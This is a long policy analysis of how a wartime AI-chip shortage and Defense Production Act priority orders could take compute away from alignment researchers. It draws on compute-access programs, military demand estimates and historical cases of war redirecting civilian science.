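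In Australia, AI research has added to the load on already overstretched shared university supercomputers and pushed academics toward private facilities that may not suit their needs, according to Times Higher Education's *Access to supercomputers under more pressure as AI boosts demand* (2026). This would matter in a wartime chip shortage because researchers who move from public machines to private ones start paying the market price.

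Rich universities are buying their own AI chips. Harvard is considering spending about $25 million on a new cluster that could roughly double its AI computing capacity, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026). Its Kempner Institute, launched with a $500 million gift from Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, already owns 1,144 GPUs, including 424 H200s and 384 H100s, but normally limits each user to 16 at once. Kempner's co-director, Bernardo Sabatini, describes demand around the university as "essentially infinite".

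### What outside safety groups run on

Independent safety researchers use their own clusters, public supercomputers, donated cloud credits and models that run on a lab's chips. A price shock would affect these very differently.

The main public source of compute in the United States is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot program that began in January 2024. Its first call for proposals gave priority to research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The 35 projects it selected included work on language-model safety, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*. Universities and nonprofits can apply for 12-month awards, according to Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*. The US National Science Foundation reported that NAIRR had supported more than 800 projects by September 2026, but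 did not say how many researchers had applied, so the odds of getting an award are unclear.

NAIRR is small and owns little. CSET estimated that the pilot started with computing power equal to about 5,000 H100s. The largest contribution came from Summit, an older supercomputer that the government planned to retire in October 2024. Much of the rest depends on the goodwill of 28 private partners, which were contributing computing, models and other resources in kind, according to NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025). Under the same document, a center would receive up to $35 million over five years to run the program but could not use the money to buy research hardware. In August 2026, NSF announced a separate $100 million program for state and regional computing hubs. Hubs that have their chips before a war would keep them, but the rest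 would have to wait for delivery like other buyers.

Donated credits would lose value fastest, because donors usually set them in dollars. Microsoft, for example, offered NAIRR teams up to $3.5 million in credits for its Azure cloud, according to AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions*. If Azure's prices doubled, those credits would buy half as much computing. A cloud company could also decline to renew them when its paying customers wanted every chip. Ordinary grants would also lose buying power. At October's transaction price, $100,000 rents four H100s for about a year, but it would rent only one if the price quadrupled.

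The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, an international fund that began in 2025, gives alignment researchers grants and cloud credits from Amazon. In a shortage, the institute could increase its grants because it has government backing. Increasing the credits would be harder, because Amazon would have to give up chips that it could rent to others.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, has let outside safety researchers use a cluster of A100s for free since 2023. It opened the cluster during the H100 shortage, which suggests that nonprofits can get some compute when chips are scarce, though it helped that most large buyers wanted the newer H100s. A cluster like this is secure in a price shock if the nonprofit owns the chips or has a long fixed-price lease. If the lease is about to expire, the nonprofit would have to bid against AI companies.

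Britain has relied more on public machines. Its AI Research Resource consists mainly of two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, which researchers from 43 universities have used for 414 projects. Salmon (2026) reports in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* that an official evaluation found they had enough capacity to meet demand in their first phase. But demand has begun to strain that capacity, particularly because a government venture fund now gives startups time on the machines. In a war, researchers would still have these machines, whose running costs don't depend on chip prices, but the government could give more of the time on them to companies or the armed forces. Britain also plans to make the resource twenty times larger by 2030, and a war would cut off most of the chips needed for that.

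Outsiders who study the most advanced models usually can't use this hardware, because the developers don't release those models for others to run. These researchers send queries to the developer's servers, either for free or for a usage fee that can add up quickly. According to the American Institute of Physics, a Georgia Tech researcher once used up an institute's $1,000 monthly ChatGPT budget in a day by switching to a stronger model.

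In a shortage, labs could raise prices, cap usage or drop the services that researchers need most. The 2023 shortage produced a mild version of this. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would love it if people used its products less. He also said a lack of GPUs was delaying its plans to offer customers dedicated capacity and to let them fine-tune its models (train them further on their own data). Safety researchers use fine-tuning to test whether extra training can remove a model's safeguards. A lab might protect free access for the evaluators who test its models before release, since it benefits from their work, but graduate students lack that bargaining power.

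### Whether older and owned chips would be enough

One reply is that much academic and independent research doesn't need the best chips. In the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, 57 percent of academics used GPUs to analyse models, and most used them to run, fine-tune or train small models. Only 17 percent reported training even a small language model from scratch.

Khandelwal and colleagues also measured how long modest hardware would take to reproduce Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters that its developers had trained in three days on 64 GPUs. With standard settings, four A100s would need 41 days. The fastest combination of known software techniques they found cut this to 18 days, less than half the GPU time its developers used. Two RTX 3090 gaming cards, costing about $4,000, would need 108 days, compared with 8 days for the $130,000 machine with four H100s. So a group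 that lost its better chips could often continue at a slower pace.

Papers that used a lot of compute have not had much more influence, either. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) covers 13,921 papers from three leading language-technology conferences between 2020 and 2025. Papers that reported more GPU power got somewhat more citations, but GPU power explained little of the difference in citations. Many papers didn't report their GPUs. Researchers with few chips also choose questions they can study with few chips, so citation counts don't measure how much important work they had to leave out. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found a clearer link between total computing power and the number of papers, particularly in industry, though some highly cited papers came from institutions with little compute.

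The reply is weaker for research on large models. Four A100s would need 170 days to reproduce a 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, which is still tiny compared with frontier models, and some alignment problems may appear only in much stronger systems. The V100, Nvidia's main data-center chip before the A100, also does not support a number format that makes training large models far easier, according to a researcher quoted by Pascal.

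However, a university that owns its cluster wouldn't lose it when deliveries stopped, and it could put off retiring its oldest machines. Australian universities were still getting useful work out of V100s in 2024, seven years after Nvidia introduced them, though most of their capacity was in A100s.

Harvard might still be tempted to rent the cluster out. If customers used them around the clock, Kempner's 808 H100s and H200s would earn about $19 million a year at October's H100 price, and nearly $78 million at four times that price. Harvard could afford to turn that money down, but a university whose budget had collapsed in a wartime recession might not be able to, and its safety researchers would then lose compute that their own institution owned.

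Donors and governments could prevent some of these losses by acting before a war. Buying chips for outside researchers would be more reliable than giving them credits, as would a long fixed-price lease compared with a yearly grant. Harvard's plan suggests that a donor could pay for a cluster about the size of Kempner's with $25 million. Foundation-model projects typically take four or five months, so even a short gap in access could ruin one, and a reserve that carried researchers through the first year would help. But once deliveries had stopped, a donor could get chips only by outbidding someone who already had them. A contract could also fail in wartime if the provider refused to honor it or a government order overrode it.

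### Why a war would differ from 2023

In 2023, the supply of H100s was growing fast. A university at the back of the queue had to wait, but it eventually got chips, and TSMC could fix the bottleneck by installing more packaging equipment. If a war stopped TSMC's factories in Taiwan, almost no new AI chips would be available.

That would make ties to Nvidia less valuable, because Nvidia would have little left to allocate. Access would depend on who already held chips. Universities with their own clusters would keep what they had, and they would stop falling behind because hardly anyone could build faster machines without new chips. Isambard-AI dropped from 11th to 15th in the world supercomputer rankings between November 2025 and November 2026 only because others were building faster machines.

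Renters would probably fare worse than in 2023. Companies would be bidding for a fixed stock of chips without knowing when it would grow again, so those with cash would try to reserve capacity for years. A deep recession could instead free up chips. If investors stopped funding AI startups, many would fail and their chips would return to the rental market. One cloud executive told Pascal this might happen to A100s even in peacetime. Whether outside groups could still afford to rent would then depend on whether their budgets fell faster than those of AI companies.

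For alignment as a whole, the split between groups that own chips and groups that rent them matters more than the average slowdown. A group studying small open models on its own A100s might work at nearly its normal speed for the first few years of a shortage while capability research at the labs slowed, and the forced-pause argument depends on this difference. But a group that relies on cloud credits and a lab's newest models could slow down more than the lab itself. More outside groups will be in this position as safety research comes to depend more on AI agents that run on the labs' chips.

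## The case that militaries would take the scarce chips

Owning chips or holding a long lease protects a researcher from richer bidders, but not necessarily from the government. In a war over Taiwan, the Pentagon would want computing power for intelligence, planning and cyber operations when nobody could buy much more of it, and American law lets the Pentagon have its orders filled first. On this view, the armed forces would take the compute that alignment researchers needed to use any extra time the shortage gave them. The legal power is strong, but it's much less clear that the Pentagon would want enough chips to make a difference.

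### How a priority order works

Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept certain orders and fill them first. The Commerce Department runs the system for industrial goods and lets other agencies, including the Pentagon, put a priority rating on their orders. Companies must fill orders rated DO before unrated orders, and orders rated DX, which the Pentagon reserves for a few of its most urgent programs, before both.

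Suppose the Air Force orders 1,000 AI servers under a DO rating. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* (2016) requires the order to include a fixed delivery date, and the server company must accept it unless one of a few exceptions applies. The company can't charge the Air Force more than it charges other customers for a comparable order. If necessary to meet the date, it must delay its civilian orders, even if that means diverting servers already built for someone else. It must also put the same rating on its own orders for parts, so the priority passes to Nvidia and on to Nvidia's suppliers.

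The Air Force can't use a priority rating to hoard chips, because the rules forbid rated orders for more than the buyer needs or for delivery earlier than needed. American law also applies only within the United States, so it would bind TSMC's subsidiary in Arizona but not the South Korean factories that make much of the memory.

### Cloud services and installed chips

The priority rules cover services as well as goods, so the military could order computing time instead of new chips. The rules don't mention cloud computing by name, but their general language fits it fairly well. No court seems to have decided how they apply to it.

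If the military ordered the use of 100,000 H100s from Amazon starting in March, Amazon would normally have to accept, because it sells that service. If other customers had already reserved every chip, Amazon would have to cut some of their hours from March onward, because their unrated orders rank below the military's. An AI lab that trains models on Amazon's chips could lose part of its cluster this way. It would probably struggle to win damages, because Section 707 of the Defense Production Act protects companies that break other contracts to comply. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* notes that this section stays in force even when most of the Act expires.

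Owners have more protection. A supplier may refuse a rated order for something it provides only for its own use if it has filled no orders for it in the past two years. If it has sold some in that time, it must accept rated orders up to the quantity or share of production it sold, whichever is greater. Google uses some of its TPUs and rents out others, so it could keep some back. A university that has never rented out its cluster could probably refuse altogether, but renting to paying customers would weaken that defense.

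Besides placing individual orders, the government can allocate resources. eCFR's *Allocation Actions*, the current text of those rules, lets the Commerce Department make a company reserve capacity for future rated orders, cap how much of a resource goes to a given use, or divert "materials, services, or facilities from one purpose to another". A data center is a facility, so this could reach chips a company owns and has never rented out. But the department may allocate only if priority orders can't meet defense needs or would cause severe and prolonged disruption. It must spread the burden fairly among suppliers and set an end date. To control how a material is distributed across the civilian market, it also needs a formal finding that the president has approved.

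Under the current Defense Production Act, the government can't simply take the chips. The 1950 version allowed it to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The owner would keep the chips, and the government would pay to use them.

### Whether the Act will be in force

Most of the Act expires on December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews it. A stopgap spending law moved the date from September 30 (Congressional Record, 2026) and took effect when the president signed it on September 2 (Smith, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*, 2026). Congress had already made one short extension, from January 30 to September 30 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026).

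The Act could lapse again, as it did in October and November 2025. According to Haynes Boone, agencies couldn't issue new rated contracts during that gap, though they could arguably keep placing rated orders under existing contracts. But a lapse might not matter much in a war. The Act also lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War. In January 1991, about a week before the bombing began, President George H. W. Bush delegated similar powers under the Selective Service Act to the Commerce Department. That law still supports the priority system for military orders.

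The House is considering a longer renewal of the Defense Production Act with tighter conditions. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill that would extend the Act to September 2031 but limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April. A president could easily declare an emergency over Taiwan, so this condition would hardly restrain the Pentagon. A separate proposal, which the House Rules Committee (2026) received in June, would have limited government control of a material's civilian distribution to one year, plus an extension of up to 180 days. That limit would matter more, because a chip shortage could last several times as long.

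China's government has the requisition power that Washington gave up. Its National Defense Mobilization Law, in force since 2010, lets the state requisition civilian equipment and facilities after a mobilization order. Owners must comply, and they receive compensation. The law doesn't specifically mention AI chips, and outsiders know little about any plans to apply it to data centers. Still, Chinese cloud companies would have weaker legal grounds for refusing than American ones.

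### How such powers have worked

The Second World War showed the limits of priority ratings. The US armed forces gave top ratings to more orders than the mills could fill. A top rating no longer guaranteed any metal, so officials created new ratings above it. In November 1942 the War Production Board, which directed American industry, announced a replacement called the Controlled Materials Plan, which covered steel, copper and aluminum. The board brought it in during 1943.

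Under the plan, agencies such as the Army, the Navy and the office responsible for civilian supply estimated how much of each metal they needed in the coming quarter. The board compared the total with expected production, cut the requests to fit and gave each agency an allotment. The agencies divided their allotments among contractors, who passed shares to subcontractors. Each mill's orders then roughly matched what it could produce. The US government revived the plan for the same three metals in 1951, during the Korean War, and ended it in 1953.

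A similar plan for compute would be easier in one way, because a factory uses up a ton of steel once, while a working AI chip provides new computing time every day that officials could reassign. But someone would have to claim a share for alignment research. In 1943, civilian users had an office to argue for them. Without an equivalent, alignment researchers might get nothing simply because no agency had asked.

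In 2020 the Trump administration used the Act to get medical supplies. The health department placed a rated order with General Motors for 30,000 ventilators, and GM finished them in about five months. The main lesson for AI chips comes from vaccines, because those orders took capacity from existing customers. Horizon Therapeutics, which sold a drug for thyroid eye disease, announced in December 2020 that it would run short because its contract manufacturer, Catalent, had to use Horizon's production slots for COVID-19 vaccines. The shortage lasted into the following spring. A safety group that rents chips in a data center the military wants to use would be in much the same position.

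President Trump also invoked the Act during the 2026 war with Iran, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026). The war had strained stocks of munitions, including critical interceptor missiles. A memorandum of June 11, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*, found that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs". The Act requires this finding before companies can make voluntary agreements to cooperate, a milder step than forcing them to fill orders. Still, its use here suggests that this administration readily invokes the Act when supplies run low.

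### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon has already threatened to use the Defense Production Act against a frontier lab. Anthropic had a defense contract worth up to $200 million, and its model Claude ran on classified networks. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk, which would keep it out of defense work, or to use the Act to make it comply. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, pointed out the threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential.

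Hegseth chose the supply-chain designation, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic sued, and on March 26 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the designation and Trump's order. She found that the government had probably punished the company for its public statements. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case.

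The government never carried out its threat to use the Act, so no court had to decide whether it could. The government would have had a hard case, because a company may reject a rated order for an item it doesn't supply, and Anthropic could have argued that it had never supplied a Claude without those restrictions. A demand for computing time would be much harder to resist, because the military would be asking for something cloud companies already sell. The dispute is therefore better evidence that the Pentagon is willing to coerce an AI company than that it wants the company's chips.

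### How many AI chips a military would want

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many AI chips the US military would want in a war over Taiwan. The military's budgets and contracts allow a rough estimate if weapons and data centers are considered separately.

Weapons contain many chips, but few of them resemble an H100. A Javelin anti-tank missile needs more than 200, mostly simple or older chips for tasks such as guidance and power control. Some drones carry small AI processors like Nvidia's Jetson Orin, which Samsung makes. If each processor had 2 percent of an H100's compute, a million drones would carry as much compute as 20,000 H100s, or about 0.05 percent of a world stock of 40 million. Weapons makers might compete with AI companies for capacity at the surviving factories, but they would have little use for chips from data centers.

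Intelligence, planning and cyber work could use far more chips. Analysts want models that search satellite images and intercepted messages, planners want to simulate many versions of a battle, and cyber units can use large numbers of AI agents to look for weaknesses in enemy software. In November 2025 Amazon announced plans to spend up to $50 billion on AI data centers for US government customers, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity. At about 1.5 kilowatts per H100, including its share of the server and cooling, that could power close to 900,000 H100s, or about 2 percent of the world stock. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the data centers might hold the equivalent of several times that many. But civilian agencies would use some of that capacity, and Amazon planned to start building only in 2026, so the new data centers might have no chips if deliveries stopped soon.

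Budgets give similar numbers. The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems in 2026, mostly for drones and other uncrewed vehicles. Renting an H100 for a year costs about $24,000 at October's transaction price, so the whole sum would have rented about 560,000 of them, or 1.4 percent of the world stock. The request for 2027 reportedly included more than $50 billion for autonomous warfare, which would rent about two million, or 5 percent, if the Pentagon spent all of it on renting chips instead of buying drones.

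The military's own list of shortages consists mostly of things other than AI chips. The Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for Defense Production Act programs in 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service. The largest items the service mentions are $6.8 billion for critical chemicals, $6.4 billion for strategic materials and $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions. A peacetime budget is a poor guide to what generals would want after a month of fighting China, particularly if AI agents turned out to be good at cyber attacks. Still, military demand would have to grow several times over before it exceeded a few percent of the world's AI chips.

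### If the military took 5, 20 or 50 percent

Suppose the United States has 30 million of the world's 40 million H100-equivalents, and the military takes the same fraction from every company. The last column shows the compute of a lab that starts with 100 units.

| Military's share of US compute | H100-equivalents taken | Yearly rent at October's price | Units the lab keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 million | $36 billion | 95 |
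| 20% | 6 million | $144 billion | 80 |
| 50% | 15 million | $360 billion | 50 |

Dean and Larsen's example lab used 66 of its 100 units for capability research, 4 for research that does not advance capabilities, and 30 for customers and everything else. If the military took 5 units, the lab could serve fewer customers without cutting research. It could do the same if the military took 20, though it would lose a lot of revenue. If the military took 50, the lab would have to cut research by at least 20 units even if it stopped everything else. Cutting both kinds of research in proportion would leave about 47 units for capability research and 3 for research that does not advance capabilities.

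The 5 percent case is the most likely of the three, but it could still be bad for safety. The 4 units that include safety research are fewer than the 5 the military wants, so a lab that cut safety research first could lose all of it without touching capability research. In this case, how much the military demands therefore matters less than what each lab chooses to protect.

Losing chips to the military would also matter less than the halt in deliveries. Because of the halt, the same lab would miss out on 150 units of expected growth within a year, three times what it would lose if the military took half of its chips.

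The military looks very unlikely to take half of US compute, because the Pentagon would have to pay for it. At October's rental price, half would cost more than a third of an annual defense budget of about $1 trillion. Large buyers normally pay less than that price, but rents would probably rise in a shortage, and the rules entitle the military to equal treatment but not to a discount. If rents quadrupled, 20 percent of US compute would cost $576 billion a year, which the military would need for ships and missiles.

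### Why a small demand could still matter

Even a military that wanted only 2 or 3 percent of the world's AI chips could affect alignment research, in two ways that averages don't show.

The military would probably take over whole clusters rather than a small share of every data center, because classified work needs secure, separate machines. The requirement to spread the burden fairly applies to allocation orders but not to ordinary rated orders, so the Pentagon could place one large order with one cloud company. An order for 600,000 H100-equivalents would be 2 percent of the assumed US stock, but it could take most of one lab's largest training cluster or every chip that a smaller cloud company owns. Safety groups renting from that smaller company would lose all of that compute at once, while groups renting elsewhere would be unaffected.

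New chips would be even easier for the military to dominate. Suppose factories and packaging plants outside Taiwan could supply American buyers with only 500,000 H100-equivalents in the first year of a war. A rated order for 400,000 would equal 1 percent of the world stock but 80 percent of those deliveries. Universities waiting for new clusters and companies replacing broken machines would share the remaining 100,000.

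Priority ratings could also help some labs. A lab with a rated contract to supply the military with a model must place rated orders for the services it needs to fill that contract, which could include cloud computing. Those orders would go ahead of civilian customers' orders, including those from labs with no military work. A nonprofit studying alignment would have no rating unless the government approved a program that covered its work. The secretaries of defense, energy and homeland security can each approve programs as necessary for national defense, and one of them could decide that testing military AI for dangerous behavior qualifies. Safety researchers would have a much better chance of keeping their compute if they got that approval before a war.

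## How past wars redirected civilian science

Armed forces can redirect research by paying scientists to work on military problems, even without taking any equipment. War can also cut scientists off from colleagues abroad. Historians and economists have measured both effects. Hardly anyone has studied how war affected safety research, so most of these cases apply to alignment only by analogy.

### The American research effort in the Second World War

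In June 1940, a year and a half before the United States entered the war, the engineer Vannevar Bush persuaded President Roosevelt to set up a committee that would apply civilian science to military problems. A year later it became part of a larger agency under Bush, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). Before 1940 the federal government had paid for little research outside its own laboratories, except in agriculture. According to *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022), OSRD spent more than $536 million (over $9 billion in 2022 money) through over 2,500 contracts. This was ten to a hundred times what the government had previously invested in research.

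Ideas for new weapons and instruments came from OSRD's own scientists, the armed services or Allied governments. A small section of specialists turned each idea into a plan that listed possible contractors, a cost and a duration. A committee voted on the plans every week, and Bush made the final decision. For medical research, laboratories sent in proposals, and more than thirty committees of medical researchers reviewed them before Bush approved the best. Military officers advised on both kinds of work. OSRD mostly paid for applied research, because its leaders thought basic research should be done before a crisis.

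In the summer of 1940 the original committee surveyed universities about their staff and equipment. It favored those that could start quickly without hiring many people, so ten states received 90 percent of the money. Contractors usually began work on a letter of intent, weeks or months before anyone signed the contract. Contracts were short, often six months, and set a general objective but left the methods to the researchers.

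Universities and their scientists joined OSRD research quickly. By October 1941, two months before the attack on Pearl Harbor, it had involved 78 percent of the country's leading physicists and 52 percent of its leading chemists. A government that expects a war over Taiwan could likewise start redirecting researchers before any fighting stops chip deliveries.

Companies were harder to recruit because the first contracts let the government decide who would own any invention. Several firms refused to sign, fearing that they would put their best people on the government's problems and the government would then license the results to competitors. After long negotiations, OSRD's weapons branch let most companies patent what they invented, while the government kept a free license for defense purposes. The branch kept the stricter terms for large university projects such as radar.

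Gross and Sampat count nearly 8,000 inventions and 3,000 patents from OSRD-funded work. In *America, Jump-Started* (2023), they use data on all OSRD-funded invention to find that the spending set off clusters of new technology around the country and led to more high-tech companies and jobs, with effects lasting until at least the 1970s. They attribute this to self-reinforcing growth, as inventors and companies gathered where the wartime money had gone. So a few years of military funding can influence what a country invents for decades, even after the funding agency has closed.

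### What stopped and what sped up

Radar research took people away from other work. OSRD opened the Radiation Laboratory at MIT in late 1940 with about 20 scientists, and it grew to nearly 4,000 people. Most of its researchers were physicists and electrical engineers from universities and companies, including students and recent graduates. No full list exists of the projects they left, but academic physics lost much of its workforce for up to five years.

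The war also diverted equipment. At Berkeley, the physicist Ernest Lawrence was building a huge cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles, with money from the Rockefeller Foundation. In 1942 his team used its magnet to develop a way of separating uranium for the atomic bomb, and the cyclotron didn't begin its intended research until 1946. This is the closest wartime precedent for a government borrowing a lab's computing cluster. The physicists got the machine back, but they lost about four years of research on it.

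The opposite happened with penicillin. Researchers at Oxford had purified it by 1939 but couldn't make enough to test on people, and British drug companies were too stretched by the war to help. Howard Florey, who led the Oxford laboratory, brought the problem to the United States in 1941. OSRD's medical committee persuaded reluctant American firms to work on production, passed information between them and obtained antitrust waivers. The War Production Board helped the firms get equipment. Monthly output rose from 117.5 billion units in June 1944 to nearly 650 billion a year later, enough for about 650,000 patients. The price of 100,000 units fell from $20 to less than $1.

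The armed forces wanted penicillin because infections disabled so many soldiers, and civilian patients benefited because the same drug worked for them. But OSRD's funding drove a major shift in medical research from peacetime problems to wartime ones. A parallel attempt to synthesize penicillin ended once the natural product was plentiful, although what chemists learned from it helped them develop new penicillins in the 1950s.

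A shortage prompted some of this research. Quinine, the standard treatment for malaria, came from tree bark, and the United States lost nearly all its supply when Japan seized Java in 1942. OSRD responded with a large search for substitutes, which supported the development of chloroquine. A chip shortage would give AI companies a similar reason to look for substitutes, such as algorithms that need less compute. That would help capability research at least as much as alignment, and it could create an overhang.

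### The break in scientific contact after 1914

The First World War split the leading scientific countries into two camps, with Britain, France and later the United States on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. Journals from the enemy side arrived very late, and organizers canceled international conferences or invited only one camp. Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues for years after the war.

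*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) measures how much the First World War cut scientists off from enemy research. It combines censuses of the world's university scientists for 1900 and 1914, built from more than 60,000 records in a directory of professors, with every paper published in 160 leading journals between 1900 and 1930. After 1914, citations to recent work from the enemy camp fell by about 85 percent relative to citations to work from scientists' own countries. Scientists went on citing the other camp's prewar papers about as much as before, which suggests that they hadn't seen the new ones, rather than that they refused to cite the enemy for political reasons.

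Iaria and colleagues tested whether this mattered by comparing fields within the same country. American biochemists had relied on leading research from the other camp, while American biologists had relied more on work from home. After 1914 the biochemists' yearly output fell by about 30 percent compared with the biologists'. Across many countries and fields, scientists who had depended on the other camp's best work also produced less research that earned Nobel nominations and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents.

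Biologists lived through the same war, so this design accounts for the most obvious alternative explanation, that the war disrupted everyone's work. The result also holds when chemists, many of whom went to work on poison gas, are excluded, and obituaries show no unusual death rate among the scientists who had relied on foreign research. The 30 percent figure is the gap between two groups and doesn't measure how far science as a whole slowed.

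Losing access to the best research did the most harm. Scientists who had relied on the top 1 percent of papers, judged by citations, lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3 or 5 percent. The most productive scientists also lost much more output, in absolute terms, than the others. Alignment researchers outside the frontier labs may be similarly exposed, because many of them study models that only those labs can provide. If a lab closed off its newest models during a war, outsiders could still study older ones, but the historical evidence suggests that older models would be a poor substitute. The comparison is loose because alignment researchers would lose access to the models they study, not to ideas, as a biochemist did in 1915.

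### Military money and American physics

After 1945, most scientists left war work. Nearly all universities banned secret research from their campuses, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), and the Defense Department funded basic research there instead. The Korean War then permanently raised government research spending, according to Kevles's *Cold war and hot physics*. Defense-related agencies were the main funders of American civilian science from 1945 to 1957.

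Academic physics depended almost completely on military funding. Kaiser (2020), in *Cold War Classroom*, cites figures from the historian Paul Forman showing that the military provided 96 percent of funding for academic physics research in 1949 and 98 percent in 1954. These figures probably count money from the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency that built nuclear weapons, as military funding.

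Forman argued in *Behind Quantum Electronics* (1987) that this money changed what physicists worked on as well as how much they could do. He thought military patrons had drawn physicists toward techniques and devices useful for national security, and away from trying to understand nature at the deepest level, even though the physicists believed they were choosing their own problems. His main example was quantum electronics, the field that produced the maser and the laser.

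The history of nonlinear optics, the study of how very intense light behaves in matter, supports part of this. In the early 1960s, a group of physicists including Nicolaas Bloembergen and Charles Townes advised the government on whether lasers could shoot down missiles. According to AIP's *Light and Shadow* (2018), their study of that question launched the field. But the work also earned Bloembergen a Nobel Prize, so it's hard to argue that it diverted him from important physics.

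Bromberg's *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006) disputes Forman's claim with evidence from the same area. The papers of physicists in quantum electronics and quantum optics show that people who built military devices were also working on fundamental questions. Military sponsors allowed some of this. Physics Today's *Cold War science* reports that half of the Office of Naval Research's research money went to nonmilitary projects, mostly at universities.

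Bromberg shows that fundamental work continued, but Forman could accept that and still maintain that physicists would have done more of it with other patrons. Nobody can observe American physics without the Cold War, and without military money the field would have been much smaller. The evidence is good that military funding created new fields and influenced which problems people worked on, but it is weaker on whether fundamental physics lost anything overall.

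Forman's argument implies that a safety group with a military contract could keep its staff, its chips and its freedom to publish, yet gradually come to study the failures that matter to its sponsor. A count of papers or researchers would miss this change. Bromberg's account of physicists suggests that some safety researchers would also keep working on their own questions.

### When Congress loosened the tie

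By the mid-1960s, campus opponents of the Vietnam War were attacking military research at universities, and Pentagon auditors had found that basic research gave a disappointing return, according to a history from Optica, the professional society for optics. In 1969 Congress adopted Senator Mike Mansfield's amendment, which barred the Pentagon from funding research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation".

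Mansfield wanted the civilian National Science Foundation to become the main supporter of university science. Physics Today's *Congress Requires Relevance for DOD Research* (February 1970) reports that he aimed to cut the Pentagon's academic funding to a quarter of the foundation's by mid-1971. He didn't insist that the foundation get enough money to replace what universities lost, and said that a lower total "would not be a national calamity".

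The Pentagon first replied that nearly all its research was already relevant. It then told project managers to write a statement linking each project to a military function. Donald MacArthur, a deputy research director, admitted that this was hard to do in one step but said, "I could show it in three steps". He expected the rule to remove less money than the 13 to 15 percent cut that the Pentagon's basic and applied research already faced that year. The amendment on its own may have changed the paperwork more than the research.

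Gross, Sampat and Zhang (2026) find in *Retreating from Science* that military funding for university research fell by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s and never fully recovered. Universities then employed fewer scientists, trained fewer PhDs and produced less research. Young scientists who had Pentagon money in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave academia, and many went to industry. Some of them patented more, but innovation that built on science appears to have declined in the affected technologies. Defense patenting rose at first but fell over the long run.

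So most of these researchers didn't return to what they might have studied without the military. If alignment groups came to depend on military money during a chip shortage, they could be set back again when the war ended and the money stopped.

### Russia and Ukraine since 2022

The war in Ukraine offers more recent evidence. The best data on Ukrainian scientists come from *The effects of war on Ukrainian research*, a survey of more than 2,500 scientists led by Gaétan de Rassenfosse of the Swiss university EPFL. By the fall of 2022, about 18.5 percent of Ukraine's scientists had fled the country, and they were among its most active researchers. Of those who stayed, about 15 percent had left research, 23.5 percent had lost access to something essential for their work, and 20.8 percent couldn't physically reach their institution.

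The average Ukrainian scientist's research time fell from 13 hours a week to about 10 after Russia invaded, according to a survey reported in Times Higher Education's *Ukraine loses fifth of research capacity after Russian invasion* (2023). The survey covers only the first year of the war, and the physical damage has continued. *There is nothing apolitical about the scientists behind Russian weapons* (Hryn'ova, 2026) cites a 2024 UNESCO report that found damage to over 30 percent of the country's research infrastructure. In September 2026 a Russian drone hit the head office of Ukraine's National Academy of Sciences.

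The losses varied by field. *Frontlines and faultlines* (Ding, 2026) studied Russian and Ukrainian researchers after the escalations of 2014 and 2022. Output fell in resource-intensive fields, particularly medical research, among both researchers who left and those who stayed. This fits the claim that a shortage most hurts research that needs many resources, though these researchers also faced displacement and sanctions.

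Foreign partners kept some Ukrainian research going. *Funding, authorship patterns and citation impact of articles funded by Ukrainian agencies* (Hladchenko, 2025) finds that papers funded by Ukraine's science ministry gained more citations during the war, mainly because of highly cited work by Ukrainians who also had posts abroad. Some foreign support is tied to security. *NATO deepens research ties with Ukraine amid infrastructure attacks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that Ukrainian scientists now take part in more than 70 projects under a NATO program for civilian research relevant to security.

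Russia has lost a much smaller share of its researchers. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Haemorrhaging brains* (2024) used publication records to estimate that up to 2,500 scientists had left since the invasion. According to official-style statistics from a Moscow university, cited in UNITED24 Media's *Russia faces talent drain as war and repression drive scientists abroad*, Russia still had 338,900 researchers in early 2024, only 1,800 fewer than in 2021. The total had been falling for years before that.

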